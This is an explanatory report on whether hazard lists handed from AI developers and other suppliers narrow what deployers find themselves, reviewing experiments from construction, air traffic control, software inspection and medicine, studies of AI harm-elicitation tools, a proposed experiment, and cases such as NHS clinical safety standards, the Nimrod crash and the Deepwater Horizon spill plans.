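A well-chosen prompt can encourage a team to keep looking for hazards after it has worked through a developer's list. In hazard analysis, a prompt is anything that tells people where or how to look. It may be a specific item ("jailbreaking"), a general category ("security"), a guide word or question ("what if the answer comes too late?") or a target for how many hazards to find. In theory, categories, questions and targets should be less likely than specific items to narrow the search, because people have to find the hazards themselves. Few experiments have tested this by counting the hazards people find that the prompt didn't cover.

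### Targets

A target number of hazards is the easiest prompt to judge, because it names no hazards. Fleming and England gave a target to each of 72 students searching descriptions of four workplaces for hazards. About half read that experts usually find at least two hazards in each workplace, and the rest read that experts find at least eight.

Students given a target of eight hazards per workplace found an average of 15.5 across the four workplaces, compared with 11.0 for students given a target of two. The prompt contained only a number, so none of the extra hazards came from it. Students with the higher target also wrote about 50% more words, but they didn't spend clearly more time (a median of 17 minutes against 15). The higher target seems to have worked even though only four students ever found eight hazards in a single workplace.

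Every student saw a number, so the higher one may have led students to find more hazards, or the lower one may have led them to find fewer. In a pilot that gave no number, people found 2.5 hazards per workplace. The students told "two" found about 2.75 and those told "eight" found about 3.9, which suggests that the difference came mostly from the higher number. But the pilot had only four participants.

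Because people anchor on numbers, the length of a developer's list may set a target by accident. A deployer can also set a target on purpose, but that target should count only unlisted hazards, or the team could meet it by copying the list. The team could also pad its answers by describing one hazard in several ways. Fleming and England avoided this problem by having raters sort students' answers into kinds of hazard, so students gained nothing by rewording the same one.

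### Categories

Construction researchers have tried prompting people with sources of energy, such as gravity, motion, electricity and chemicals. The method is based on a theory that injuries happen when energy reaches people in an unwanted way, so someone who checks a building site for each source should find most of what could hurt a worker.

Albert, Jeelani and Han (2020), in *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals*, tested a three-hour session based on ten such sources. First, 45 graduate students each wrote down the hazards they could see in four photographs of real building sites. They then learned the ten categories and saw which hazards they had missed. They also looked at eye-tracking images of other people's searches, including one by a person who had concentrated on the main task and overlooked the cables around it. For each hazard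 they had missed, they chose from 13 possible reasons, such as stopping too early. Finally, they searched four new photographs.

The students found 38% of the hazards before the training and 59% afterwards. The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Seeing the answers for the first four photographs probably also taught students what the researchers counted as a hazard. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much the categories alone contributed.

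The gain was in the total number of hazards found. In an example photograph that Albert and colleagues published, all eight hazards are labelled with an energy source. A tired worker or a confusing instruction doesn't fit easily under any of these labels, and the experiment had no separate count of such hazards. If the categories had drawn attention away from them, the scores might not have shown it.

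Before the training, the students blamed missed hazards on stopping too early 360 times, 17% of all the reasons they gave. Afterwards they did so 47 times, or 6%. They had just learned that stopping early was a mistake, so they may have been less willing to admit it, but a list of categories plausibly reminds people that they have places left to look. They cited unfamiliarity with tools and equipment almost as often as before (101 times, down from 121), which makes sense because a category may remind people to look at a saw, but they can't learn from it whether the saw runs on petrol or electricity.

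No equally simple theory explains how AI causes harm, so good categories are harder to write. The chapter headings in a system card come from the developer's view of the model. A team that used only those headings to look for harms from GOV.UK Chat could easily miss the people who got no answer.

### Specific items

Researchers have tested long lists of specific items in air traffic control, where security specialists use catalogues of threats (things that could harm a system, such as someone jamming a radar). In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, De Gramatica and colleagues (2015) studied whether these catalogues help air traffic professionals. Labunets gives detailed results in a PhD thesis.

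Fifteen professionals from Italian companies had two days to assess a remote control tower, where controllers watch the airport through cameras instead of windows. Some used a catalogue of 32 threats specific to air traffic, others used a catalogue of 621 general computer security threats, and five had no catalogue. Independent industry experts then rated the threats each person identified from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and gave low marks to threats that weren't specific to the tower.

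| Group | People | Average rating of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 4.1 |
| Security experts without a catalogue | 5 | 2.8 |
| Other professionals with a catalogue | 6 | 2.5 |

The difference between the two groups of security experts is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), although nine people are a very small sample. Labunets used ratings because anyone with a catalogue could copy out as many threats as they liked, which would have made a count meaningless. The ratings measure the quality of the whole analysis, so the gain could have come from threats in the catalogue, threats outside it, or both.

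One assessor singled out the best analysis because only it included a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of safe distance between aircraft. Judging by the group averages, a security expert with a catalogue wrote it, so having a catalogue evidently didn't stop this person from including that threat. But a participant without a catalogue described colleagues getting lost in the general catalogue and ending up "always with the same two or three items".

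Labunets also reports an experiment with nine pairs of master's students. Pairs using the 32-threat catalogue got an average rating of 3.3 for their threats, and pairs using the 621-threat catalogue got 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A list almost 20 times as long therefore brought no visible benefit. Students still considered the shorter catalogue more useful, which suggests users' opinions are a poor guide to how well a list works.

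A catalogue may need a method to go with it. Labunets cites an earlier experiment on software requirements in which people did significantly better with both a catalogue and a systematic method than with either alone.

### A different question for each person

Software engineers often inspect a specification, the document that describes what a program must do, for faults before anyone writes the program. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) compared three ways of finding these faults in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, with 48 graduate students working in teams of three.

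- Free readers received a description of eight general types of fault, such as missing functions and ambiguous information.
- Checklist readers also received detailed questions, such as whether the document defined all interfaces clearly. Everyone in the team used the same questions.
- Scenario readers each followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of faults, and each team member had a different class.

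Teams with scenarios found the largest share of the known faults, and teams with checklists did no better than teams that read with neither. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, found the same pattern among 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The teams with neither already had the eight general types of fault, so the result suggests that adding specific questions to general categories achieves little if every reader asks the same questions.

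In the student experiment, scenario readers were better at finding the faults their own procedure covered and not detectably worse at finding others. This is unusually direct evidence on whether prompts narrow the search, but it may not be reliable. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the comparison with the original researchers' materials and found no advantage for scenarios. They also had difficulty adapting the materials to people with different skills and a different working culture.

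Dividing the work can help a team even if it narrows what each member sees. Suppose that three people search independently and each has a 30% chance of finding any given hazard. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Now suppose each person gets a different prompt, which raises their chance of finding the hazards it covers from 30% to 60%. If their chance of finding any other hazard stays at 30%, the team's chance of finding a hazard covered by one of the prompts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7² ≈ 80%. If their chance of finding any other hazard falls to 15%, the team's chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.85² ≈ 71%.

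| How the team searches | Hazard covered by one person's prompt | Hazard covered by nobody's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 66% | 66% |
| Different prompts, no narrowing | 80% | 66% |
| Different prompts, with narrowing | 71% | 39% |

In this invented example, narrowed individuals still make a better team for hazards that at least one person's prompt covers, but a much worse team for hazards that no prompt covers. A deployer that divides up the search this way might therefore leave one person without a prompt. If that person keeps a 30% chance of finding any given hazard, the team's chance of finding one that no prompt covers rises from 39% to 49%.

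How a team pools its findings also matters. Porter and Votta found that meetings brought no net gain, because the new faults discovered in them were offset by faults that individuals had found but never reported to the group. Lanubile and Visaggio also found that meetings didn't improve detection. A deployer would benefit from collecting each person's written notes as well as the minutes.

### Prompts about reasoning

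Some checklists ask people to examine how they are thinking. Those for doctors ask whether they have considered alternatives or settled on an answer too soon. Unlike the list of 17 causes of breathlessness, these checklists name no diagnoses, so any improvement must come from ideas they didn't supply.

Diagnostic checklists have mostly had disappointing results. In a Dutch experiment, 42 trainee GPs interpreted nine recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A week later they interpreted the same nine with a checklist of either questions about biases in their reasoning or features of the recording to check. Average accuracy was 55% without a checklist, 61% with the questions about reasoning and 63% with the list of features. The improvement could be due to chance or to having seen the recordings before. In most earlier experiments, questions about reasoning made no difference to accuracy,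 while lists of relevant medical content often reduced errors slightly.

There is even less evidence from engineering. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* (Emmons, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2018) presents an 11-step checklist for aerospace projects that directs teams to records of similar past projects and encourages them to use several methods and points of view. Emmons and colleagues asked experienced professionals whether the checklist seemed valuable, but didn't count the risks people found with it.

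Telling a team to "think about what we might have missed" is therefore unlikely to help much. The more successful prompts gave people a place to look, a procedure to follow or a number to aim for.

### Novices, experts and the form of a list

Albert and colleagues report that prompts helped weaker students most, but much of this pattern could be chance. They estimate that a student who began by finding 30% of hazards improved by 26 percentage points, and one who began at 50% improved by 12. However, a student who happened to get four difficult photographs first would score badly and then improve with an easier set, whatever the training had taught them. If weaker students had really caught up, the scores should have moved closer together, but their spread (standard deviation) was 6.8 points both before and after.

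In the air traffic experiment, by contrast, security experts clearly did better with a catalogue. There was no group of non-experts without one, so the benefit to non-experts is unknown. In interviews, novices tended to treat the catalogue as a starting point, while experts preferred to use their own experience first and then check the catalogue for anything they had forgotten. Experts, unlike novices, could also tell when an entry was too general to be useful. This might explain why a catalogue helped these experts while a decision aid made knowledgeable company directors worse at assessing fraud, though both experiments were too limited to settle it.

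Experience may also matter less than how people search. Maytorena and others, cited by Emmons and colleagues, found that training in risk management and the way people look for information influence how well they identify risks, and that experience matters less than is usually assumed. In the software experiments, students and professional developers found different numbers of faults, but both groups did best with scenarios.

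Most deployers know their own service well but are new to language models, like the air traffic professionals who had no security background. For hazards inside the model, they probably need specific items with explanations, because a category or target can't give them knowledge they lack. For hazards in their own service, open questions and a target for unlisted hazards look more promising. A developer that covers both kinds of hazard in one long list of items gives deployers the least help with the hazards they are best placed to find.

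## Has the effect been tested on people assessing AI systems?

A search of research preprints from mid-2025 to late 2026 found no study that randomly gave only some deployers a developer's hazard list and counted the unlisted hazards each group found. One may exist in a journal or company report that the search didn't cover. But Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, called for controlled studies of how AI-written hazard analyses affect what safety engineers find on their own, which suggests the question was still open last spring.

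Several studies come close to testing this effect. Researchers gave people who build AI products a taxonomy, suggestions from a language model or stories about failures, and then looked at the harms they listed. Most of the studies measured the total number of harms or the quality of the answers, which can show that an aid helped but not whether people found fewer of the harms it left out.

### Listing harms before and after using an aid

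The most informative study, *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), tested a tool of the same name for people who write prompts for language models. The tool shows news reports about similar AI products that went wrong. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the new product, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. Users can edit these suggestions and add their own on a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

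The 42 participants worked at Google, half of them as software engineers. Each completed three tasks:

1. They spent up to ten minutes alone listing the harms that an email summariser could cause.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes doing the same for software that detects toxic text, with the help of an aid.
3. They spent up to ten minutes alone again, this time on an article summariser.

In the middle task, 14 people used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite and 14 used a conventional guide. The guide combined questions from Microsoft with a taxonomy of 20 types of harm, such as stereotyping.

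| Aid in the middle task | Average change in harms listed alone |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Conventional guide | −0.14 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the two increases (p = 0.003 and p = 0.0003). People using the guide showed no gain, but this does not establish narrowing. The drop was tiny, and three people listed fewer harms than before, possibly because the guide had tired them out. No group did the middle task without an aid, so the effects of practice and fatigue alone are unknown. The guide lowered the count by about one harm if practice alone would have added one, but it helped if fatigue alone would have removed one.

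The count could also hide narrowing, because it combined harms that fit the taxonomy with harms that didn't. If someone replaced two of their own ideas with two from the taxonomy, the count would stay the same. The guide does seem to have affected what people looked for. Several users called the taxonomy a "mental checklist", and some began to think more about under-represented groups. But Wang and colleagues didn't report whether other kinds of harm disappeared from users' lists.

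Farsight's suggestions sometimes led people to harms that the tool hadn't listed. For the toxicity detector, it suggested that online moderators might use the software to find abuse and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. One participant combined the two and added that hate groups who felt censored could send moderators death threats. A developer's list could widen deployers' search in the same way.

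In the last task, these participants no longer had the aid and were analysing a different product, so the study measured what they had learned from the aid. A deployer can consult the developer's list while searching for hazards in its own service, which could produce a stronger effect in either direction.

Many people who build AI products may also look for so few hazards that a list would have little to narrow. When Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees while designing the tool, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they typically considered harms when writing prompts.

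Seven researchers rated the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms that participants listed, with three ratings for each harm. They barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study found no change in the average likelihood or severity of the harms people listed, but with ratings this inconsistent, it could easily have missed one. Testing whether a list makes deployers overlook the most serious hazards will require a better measure.

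### Model suggestions compared with a template

*PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of helping 24 AI practitioners who were not privacy experts to assess privacy risks. Twelve filled in a template, while the other twelve could also ask a language model for suggestions. Both groups followed the same steps and used the same taxonomy of twelve types of privacy risk. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which method had produced them.

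The experts rated the risks on a six-point scale. Risks from the group with suggestions averaged 5.1 for relevance and 5.5 for severity, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 for the template group. Some of this advantage may come from the model's writing, because participants could copy its text, and the experts also found these descriptions much clearer.

Everyone had to choose exactly three risks, so the study couldn't measure coverage. Someone who had thought of ten risks would report three, the same as someone who had thought of only three. Participants also couldn't report a risk outside the twelve types.

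Some participants raised worries about narrowing that the researchers' measures had not prompted. One wrote down ideas before looking at the model's suggestions, "just making sure that doesn't create bias in my head". Another stopped to check whether the report already included the risks they had considered most important beforehand. A third expected less experienced colleagues to accept whatever the model suggested. These comments show that practitioners find the effect plausible, but they are weak evidence of whether it occurs, because people are poor judges of what they have failed to think of.

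### Risk reports, stories and past incidents

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), by the researchers who compiled the AI Model Risk Catalog, describes a tool that writes a risk report for an AI model. The tool draws on the model cards in that catalog and 649 reported incidents. In one study, 50 developers had to argue for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card. In another, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company. With the tool's reports, they gave better reasons and made more cautious choices.

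The participants were in a position close to a deployer's, because they read someone else's list of risks before deciding how to use a model. But the researchers measured which report people preferred and how they chose a model. Those measures don't show whether people considered risks the reports omitted, since a reader could choose carefully between two models using only the listed risks.

Stories about failures may encourage people to search for longer. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom had no strong interest in responsible AI (RAI). The practitioners looked for fairness problems in their own projects, first without stories and then with two that a language model had written about their product. Some got plain stories, while others got "sticky" ones, which were more concrete, severe and surprising. In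 one sticky story, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it.

| | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, without and then with stories | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed, without and then with stories | 1.46, then 1.31 | 1.31, then 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the task with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

With the sticky stories, people spent three times as long but found fewer harms per minute than before (0.14 against 0.24). The extra harms therefore seem to have come from longer effort, although people spent some of that time reading. This matters for narrowing because a hazard list could do damage by making people stop early.

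The new categories may include harms that the stories described, so the result doesn't show that people found more unlisted harms. Everyone also did the task without stories first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of story, since both groups had the same amount.

Some readers of plain stories reused them. One asked, "can I just copy and paste it", and another wrote that the harms were the ones in the scenarios. Nahar and colleagues had seen similar behaviour when they observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and a team filled in its risk templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. These teams treated the document as the whole task, which is how narrowing happens in an organisation,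 rather than searching for harms and losing ideas because of a list. The observations come from one organisation and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether the templates made these teams search less or whether the teams would not have searched anyway.

RiskLens, a tool that finds past AI incidents relevant to a new product, has had a weaker test. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) had 21 people, mostly students and researchers, draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revise it after using the tool. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven qualities, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and the experiments with car fault trees give a strong reason to distrust people's own ratings of completeness.

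RiskLens users noticed things that the tool's incident descriptions left out, such as vulnerable groups and differences in national law. Tang and colleagues, who had explicitly asked for feedback on the tool, added 13 new features as a result. This suggests that people can find gaps in a structured list when asked to criticise it. It doesn't show that they would do so while using the list at work.

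### When a language model writes the list

Deployers can now ask a language model for a hazard list instead of relying on the developer's documents, and some tools also fill in the forms. *LITMUS* (2026) describes one such tool, which selects risks from a fixed taxonomy for a particular use of AI and adds supporting literature. People checked whether its citations were correct, but the evaluation didn't test whether readers then found risks outside the taxonomy.

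Siddique's theory, which multiplies several effects together, predicts that such lists will narrow the search severely. An engineer who starts from an AI-written analysis may think only of similar failures, spend most of their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard it doesn't mention. Managers may also allow less time for the search if they see the analysis appear within minutes.

In the example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. The engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed falls to

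0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 9%.

The factors stand for similar thinking, time spent on checking, self-doubt and a shorter schedule. The total is then 65% + 35% × 9%, or about 68%, well below the 85% the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique chose these factors as illustrations and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The implied fall, from 85% to 9%, is far larger than any in the checklist experiments. Kämmer's medical students still thought of the right diagnosis in 66% of cases when their list lacked it, compared with 69% without a list. The calculation also assumes that someone who spends 70% less time searching finds 70% fewer hazards. People tend to find the obvious hazards early, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

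With Siddique's starting figures, the AI's list would lower the total share of hazards found only if the engineer's finding rate for the remaining hazards fell below 57%. A fall of 12 percentage points, roughly the largest consistent with the medical students' data, would leave that rate at 73% and raise the total to about 91%. The theory shows what researchers need to measure, but its example is not evidence that AI-written lists do more harm than good.

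### How well do models find hazards?

Tests of older models mostly measured how many of their suggestions were valid. Siddique cites one test in which 64% of a model's answers contained useful information, and another in which only 19–37% of the scenarios that four models produced for a HAZOP made sense. Today's models are much more capable, so these figures are probably out of date. They also don't measure coverage, because a model that listed a single real hazard and nothing else would score perfectly on validity and still miss almost all the others.

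In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts using STPA ask how each action that controls a system could cause harm, for example by coming too late or not at all. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 such unsafe actions per system. Much of this volume comes from the surrounding software, which creates an empty entry for every combination of action and error type and has the model fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply.

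The tool's developers also had it analyse its own design. A pair of strong Claude models arrived at 18 of the 21 principles for the tool's analyses and all 8 principles for governing its use. A weaker pair arrived at 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. This suggests that better models leave out less, but the list they were scored against came from the same kind of analysis, and software judged the matches by looking for certain words. The test didn't estimate how many real hazards a model finds, and no such estimate turned up for current models.

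Tetteh and colleagues also varied which principles they gave the model, and it raised the most hazards specific to AI tools when they gave it no principles. This is one result from a crude word-matching test, but it raises the possibility that lists can narrow a model's search as well as a person's. Feffer, Qian and colleagues likewise found, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), that the definitions and examples of harm given to AI testing agents affected how often the agents' attacks succeeded.

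### Similar suggestions for everyone

A model can help each deployer find more hazards while making deployers' lists more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each had more ideas, but their ideas were more similar to one another's because ChatGPT gave different people similar suggestions. Asking the model again doesn't fully solve this, because separate sessions with language models tend to produce less varied ideas than separate groups of people do, according to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026).

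Suppose that ten councils use similar chatbots, and each finds 40% of the unlisted hazards. If they search independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the chance that at least one council finds a given hazard is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99%.

If the councils all ask the same model and get the same answers, each might find 50% of the hazards. Each would be better off, but they would all miss the same half. Real cases would fall between these extremes.

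Using models from different companies may not help much. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that the models' ideas tend to converge, even when better prompts make individual ideas more unusual. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across providers didn't restore the lost variety. All this research concerns creative or written work. Convergence could be less of a problem in hazard analysis, where several models may agree because a hazard is real and important.

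If Anthropic's staff never thought of a hazard, they probably did not train their model, Claude, to raise it. Claude may also have learned from the same public taxonomies that shaped the system card. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments by developers to look for new areas of risk, so such gaps could persist. GDS might therefore ask Claude about the dangers of GOV.UK Chat and get a list that looks independent but has many of the same omissions as Anthropic's documents.

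This is an inference, and no study appears to have tested it. A good argument against it is that Claude was trained on text that includes accounts of rejected benefit claims and unhelpful phone lines, so it could easily suggest that some users will get no answer. It would have more trouble suggesting an undiscovered fault of its own, such as regularly misinterpreting one way of phrasing a question, because nobody has written about it. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by asking several companies' models about the same service and comparing the answers with problems that its users later reported.

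### The missing experiment

An experiment on narrowing would need a real AI service that had run long enough for its problems to come to light. People who build or manage such services would get one hour to find its hazards. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- People in the control group read a description of the service.
- People in the list group read the same description and the developer's hazard list.
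- People in the reading group read the description and a technical document as long as the list, which names no hazards.

The reading group is included because any long document could tire people or use up their time. If the list group found fewer unlisted hazards than both other groups, the list's contents would be the likely cause. If the list and reading groups did equally badly, the problem would be the reading. Further groups could read a list written by a language model, or search for hazards before reading the developer's list.

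The main measure would be the number of different unlisted hazards each person found. Judges who didn't know which group each person was in would remove the listed hazards from everyone's answers, merge duplicates and decide which of the remaining entries were genuine. Since the Farsight raters agreed so poorly, the researchers should also check the answers against problems users had reported. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) shows that such reports can contain hazards experts have left out. Its analysis of Reddit posts found people grieving after a company discontinued their AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy the paper reviewed.

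Software would record when people wrote each entry and when they stopped, and the researchers would sort the hazards by how closely they resembled those on the list.

The number of participants depends on how small a loss the experiment should detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d hazards between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 16s² / d²

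people, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual counts vary. The Farsight results imply a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.4 harms. Those figures describe changes in people's total counts, so they are only a rough guide, and 2.5 is a safer assumption. Suppose also that people without the list find four unlisted hazards on average.

| Loss to detect | Unlisted hazards found with the list | People needed per group |
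|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 25 |
| A quarter | 3 | 100 |
| An eighth | 3.5 | 400 |

A hundred people per group, or 300 in total, would be a reasonable target. Paying participants $41 for an hour, as Wang and colleagues did, would cost about $12,000, plus the judges' time. With 14 people per group, as in the Farsight study, the experiment could reliably detect a loss only if the list made people miss about two thirds of the unlisted hazards they would otherwise have found. Detecting a loss as small as the one among the medical students would take more than 3,000 people per group, but a loss that small would matter much less to most deployers.

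If participants worked in teams, each team would count as one person in this calculation, making the experiment far more expensive. To study organisations that treat responding to the developer's list as their only duty, researchers would need to follow deployers at work and compare the hazards they recorded with those in the documents they had received.

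## What has happened where suppliers already pass hazard analyses to users?

Suppliers in several industries have given their customers hazard analyses for years. Nobody seems to have counted the unlisted hazards that customers found with and without these documents, but surveys, inspections and inquiries give some idea of how customers used them. The figures for health software in England and chemicals in Europe come from hundreds of organisations. The evidence on a British military aircraft and the oil industry's spill plans comes from disaster investigations, so it probably makes handovers look worse than they usually are.

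### Health software in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has one safety standard for companies that make health software and another for organisations that use it. Under the first, DCB0129, the manufacturer looks for ways its product could harm patients. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents the manufacturer must produce, including a hazard log, which is a running record of hazards and their safeguards, and a safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe. Under the second, DCB0160, the hospital or other organisation that deploys the product makes its own assessment. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation each need a clinical safety officer, a health professional with training in digital safety.

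A manufacturer can give the same safety case to every customer, but each customer has to assess the product in its own setting. For example, the manufacturer of a program for booking hospital appointments might list a fault that sends reminders to the wrong patient, but only the hospital would know that one of its clinics still takes bookings on paper. A hospital that follows the standards therefore can't treat the manufacturer's list as complete.

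In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations how many of their systems had each safety case. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments, and most also gave figures on safety cases.

| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
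| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations didn't answer every question. Nearly 80% of deployments had no safety case from the organisation using them. Some organisations may have done the work and lost the paperwork, but others gave reasons for not doing it. One didn't ask suppliers for safety cases when it bought software. Another started its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A third reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when it developed them further. None of these three reasons was that a supplier's hazard list had reassured the organisation.

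Oskrochi and colleagues mention deployers that barely changed a template or adopted another organisation's safety case without adapting it, but they didn't examine the safety cases. No study appears to have counted the hazards that NHS organisations add to a manufacturer's list. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, supports the standards but argues that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. Neither source shows how common these problems are.

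Some hazards could escape both the manufacturer's analysis and the hospital's. Oskrochi and colleagues cite a failure in England's breast screening programme, where incompatible IT systems and a faulty failsafe affected 122,000 women between 2009 and 2018. A manufacturer that studies only its own product can easily miss such a hazard, and so can a hospital that assesses its systems one at a time. AI products often combine parts from several companies, so they are likely to have the same problem.

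The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must still only "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than having to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow NHS England to make future versions binding, including on IT suppliers. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. In earlier focus groups, participants said that the standards didn't deal adequately with AI or with interactions between complex systems.

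NHS England says the standards have led to thousands of clinical safety officers being trained and to electronic patient records being introduced more safely. It is responsible for the standards and gives no figures for the harm they have prevented. But all 11 focus groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory, and about 1,600 deployments in the survey had both safety cases. Thirteen organisations, including one trust with 50 systems, had both for every system they used, so a deployer with a moderate number of products can do this work.

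### The Nimrod aircraft

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod aircraft already had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2009) describes in *The Nimrod Review* how the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up together, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. BAE, whose predecessors had built and modernised the Nimrods, did most of the analysis. The Polish aviation publication Altair puts the value of the safety case programme at £400,000.

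BAE left 40% of the hazards in the analysis "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints. A hazard could be both, so between 40% and 70% of the entries were incomplete. BAE had not properly assessed hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot pipe, and had left it both open and unclassified.

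The fire hazard that Haddon-Cave blamed for the crash was therefore on the list, and the ministry could have used the list to ask BAE what remained to be done. Failing to act on the hazard doesn't count as narrowing, which concerns unlisted hazards.

Haddon-Cave concluded that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE had misled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into thinking the work was complete. The ministry's team was also under financial pressure, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his account of how cuts and reorganisation affected the team's work. The article also gives his list of common faults in safety cases, including too little input from the people who operate the equipment, neglect of ageing, and writing the document to confirm that the equipment is safe. He also criticised auditors for checking how a company had produced its safety case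 instead of what was in it.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* includes the companies' replies. BAE said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ wanted time to study the findings. Even if BAE was right about the cause, the entries left open in the hazard analysis were a serious fault.

A deployer that reads about a known weakness in a system card could similarly assume that the developer has dealt with it. But the ministry commissioned an analysis of its own aircraft and helped to write it, whereas most AI deployers receive a general document that they had no part in. The ministry had a much better chance to find out what was unfinished, and still missed it. Hiring QinetiQ as an independent adviser didn't help, because QinetiQ attended the same meetings and received the same false impression.

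Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that he wanted these to be succinct and home-grown, among other things. That would leave more of the thinking to the organisation that runs the equipment.

### Oil spill plans in the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil began to flow from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico. Two months later, members of Congress questioned the heads of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell about their plans for large spills. The transcript is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010).

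These spill response plans show what can happen when several organisations adopt the same safety text, although they weren't full hazard analyses and came from a contractor rather than a supplier of drilling equipment. The contractor, The Response Group, wrote all five plans, each more than 500 pages long, and Representative Ed Markey said their content was 90% identical. Four covered the protection of walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, and three gave a phone number for a scientist who had died in 2005.

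The more serious gap was in what to do if nobody could shut off a well on the seabed. BP and ExxonMobil both said, in the same words, that the company would activate its spill plan and "assemble a team of technical experts". Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes investigators who found that BP's only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes a long time.

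BP had planned on paper for a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, while estimates of the actual leak were around 40,000. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said regulators required companies to calculate such a scenario using official methods, the Press Herald reported. The companies had therefore identified the danger and estimated its size without working out how to stop it.

Tillerson told the committee that the walruses came from a wider study of marine mammals and that regulations prescribed much of the plans' content. Chevron's chief executive also pointed to the guidelines of the regulator, the Minerals Management Service. The regulator had therefore helped to shape the plans it was checking. It approved every one, according to Mufson and Eilperin (2010) in *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*.

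The mention of walruses in the plans is strong evidence that nobody at four companies had compared that section with conditions in the Gulf, but weak evidence that the text narrowed anyone's thinking, because a document can hardly influence people who haven't read it. Much the same applies to a deployer that pastes a developer's hazard list into its own records without reading it.

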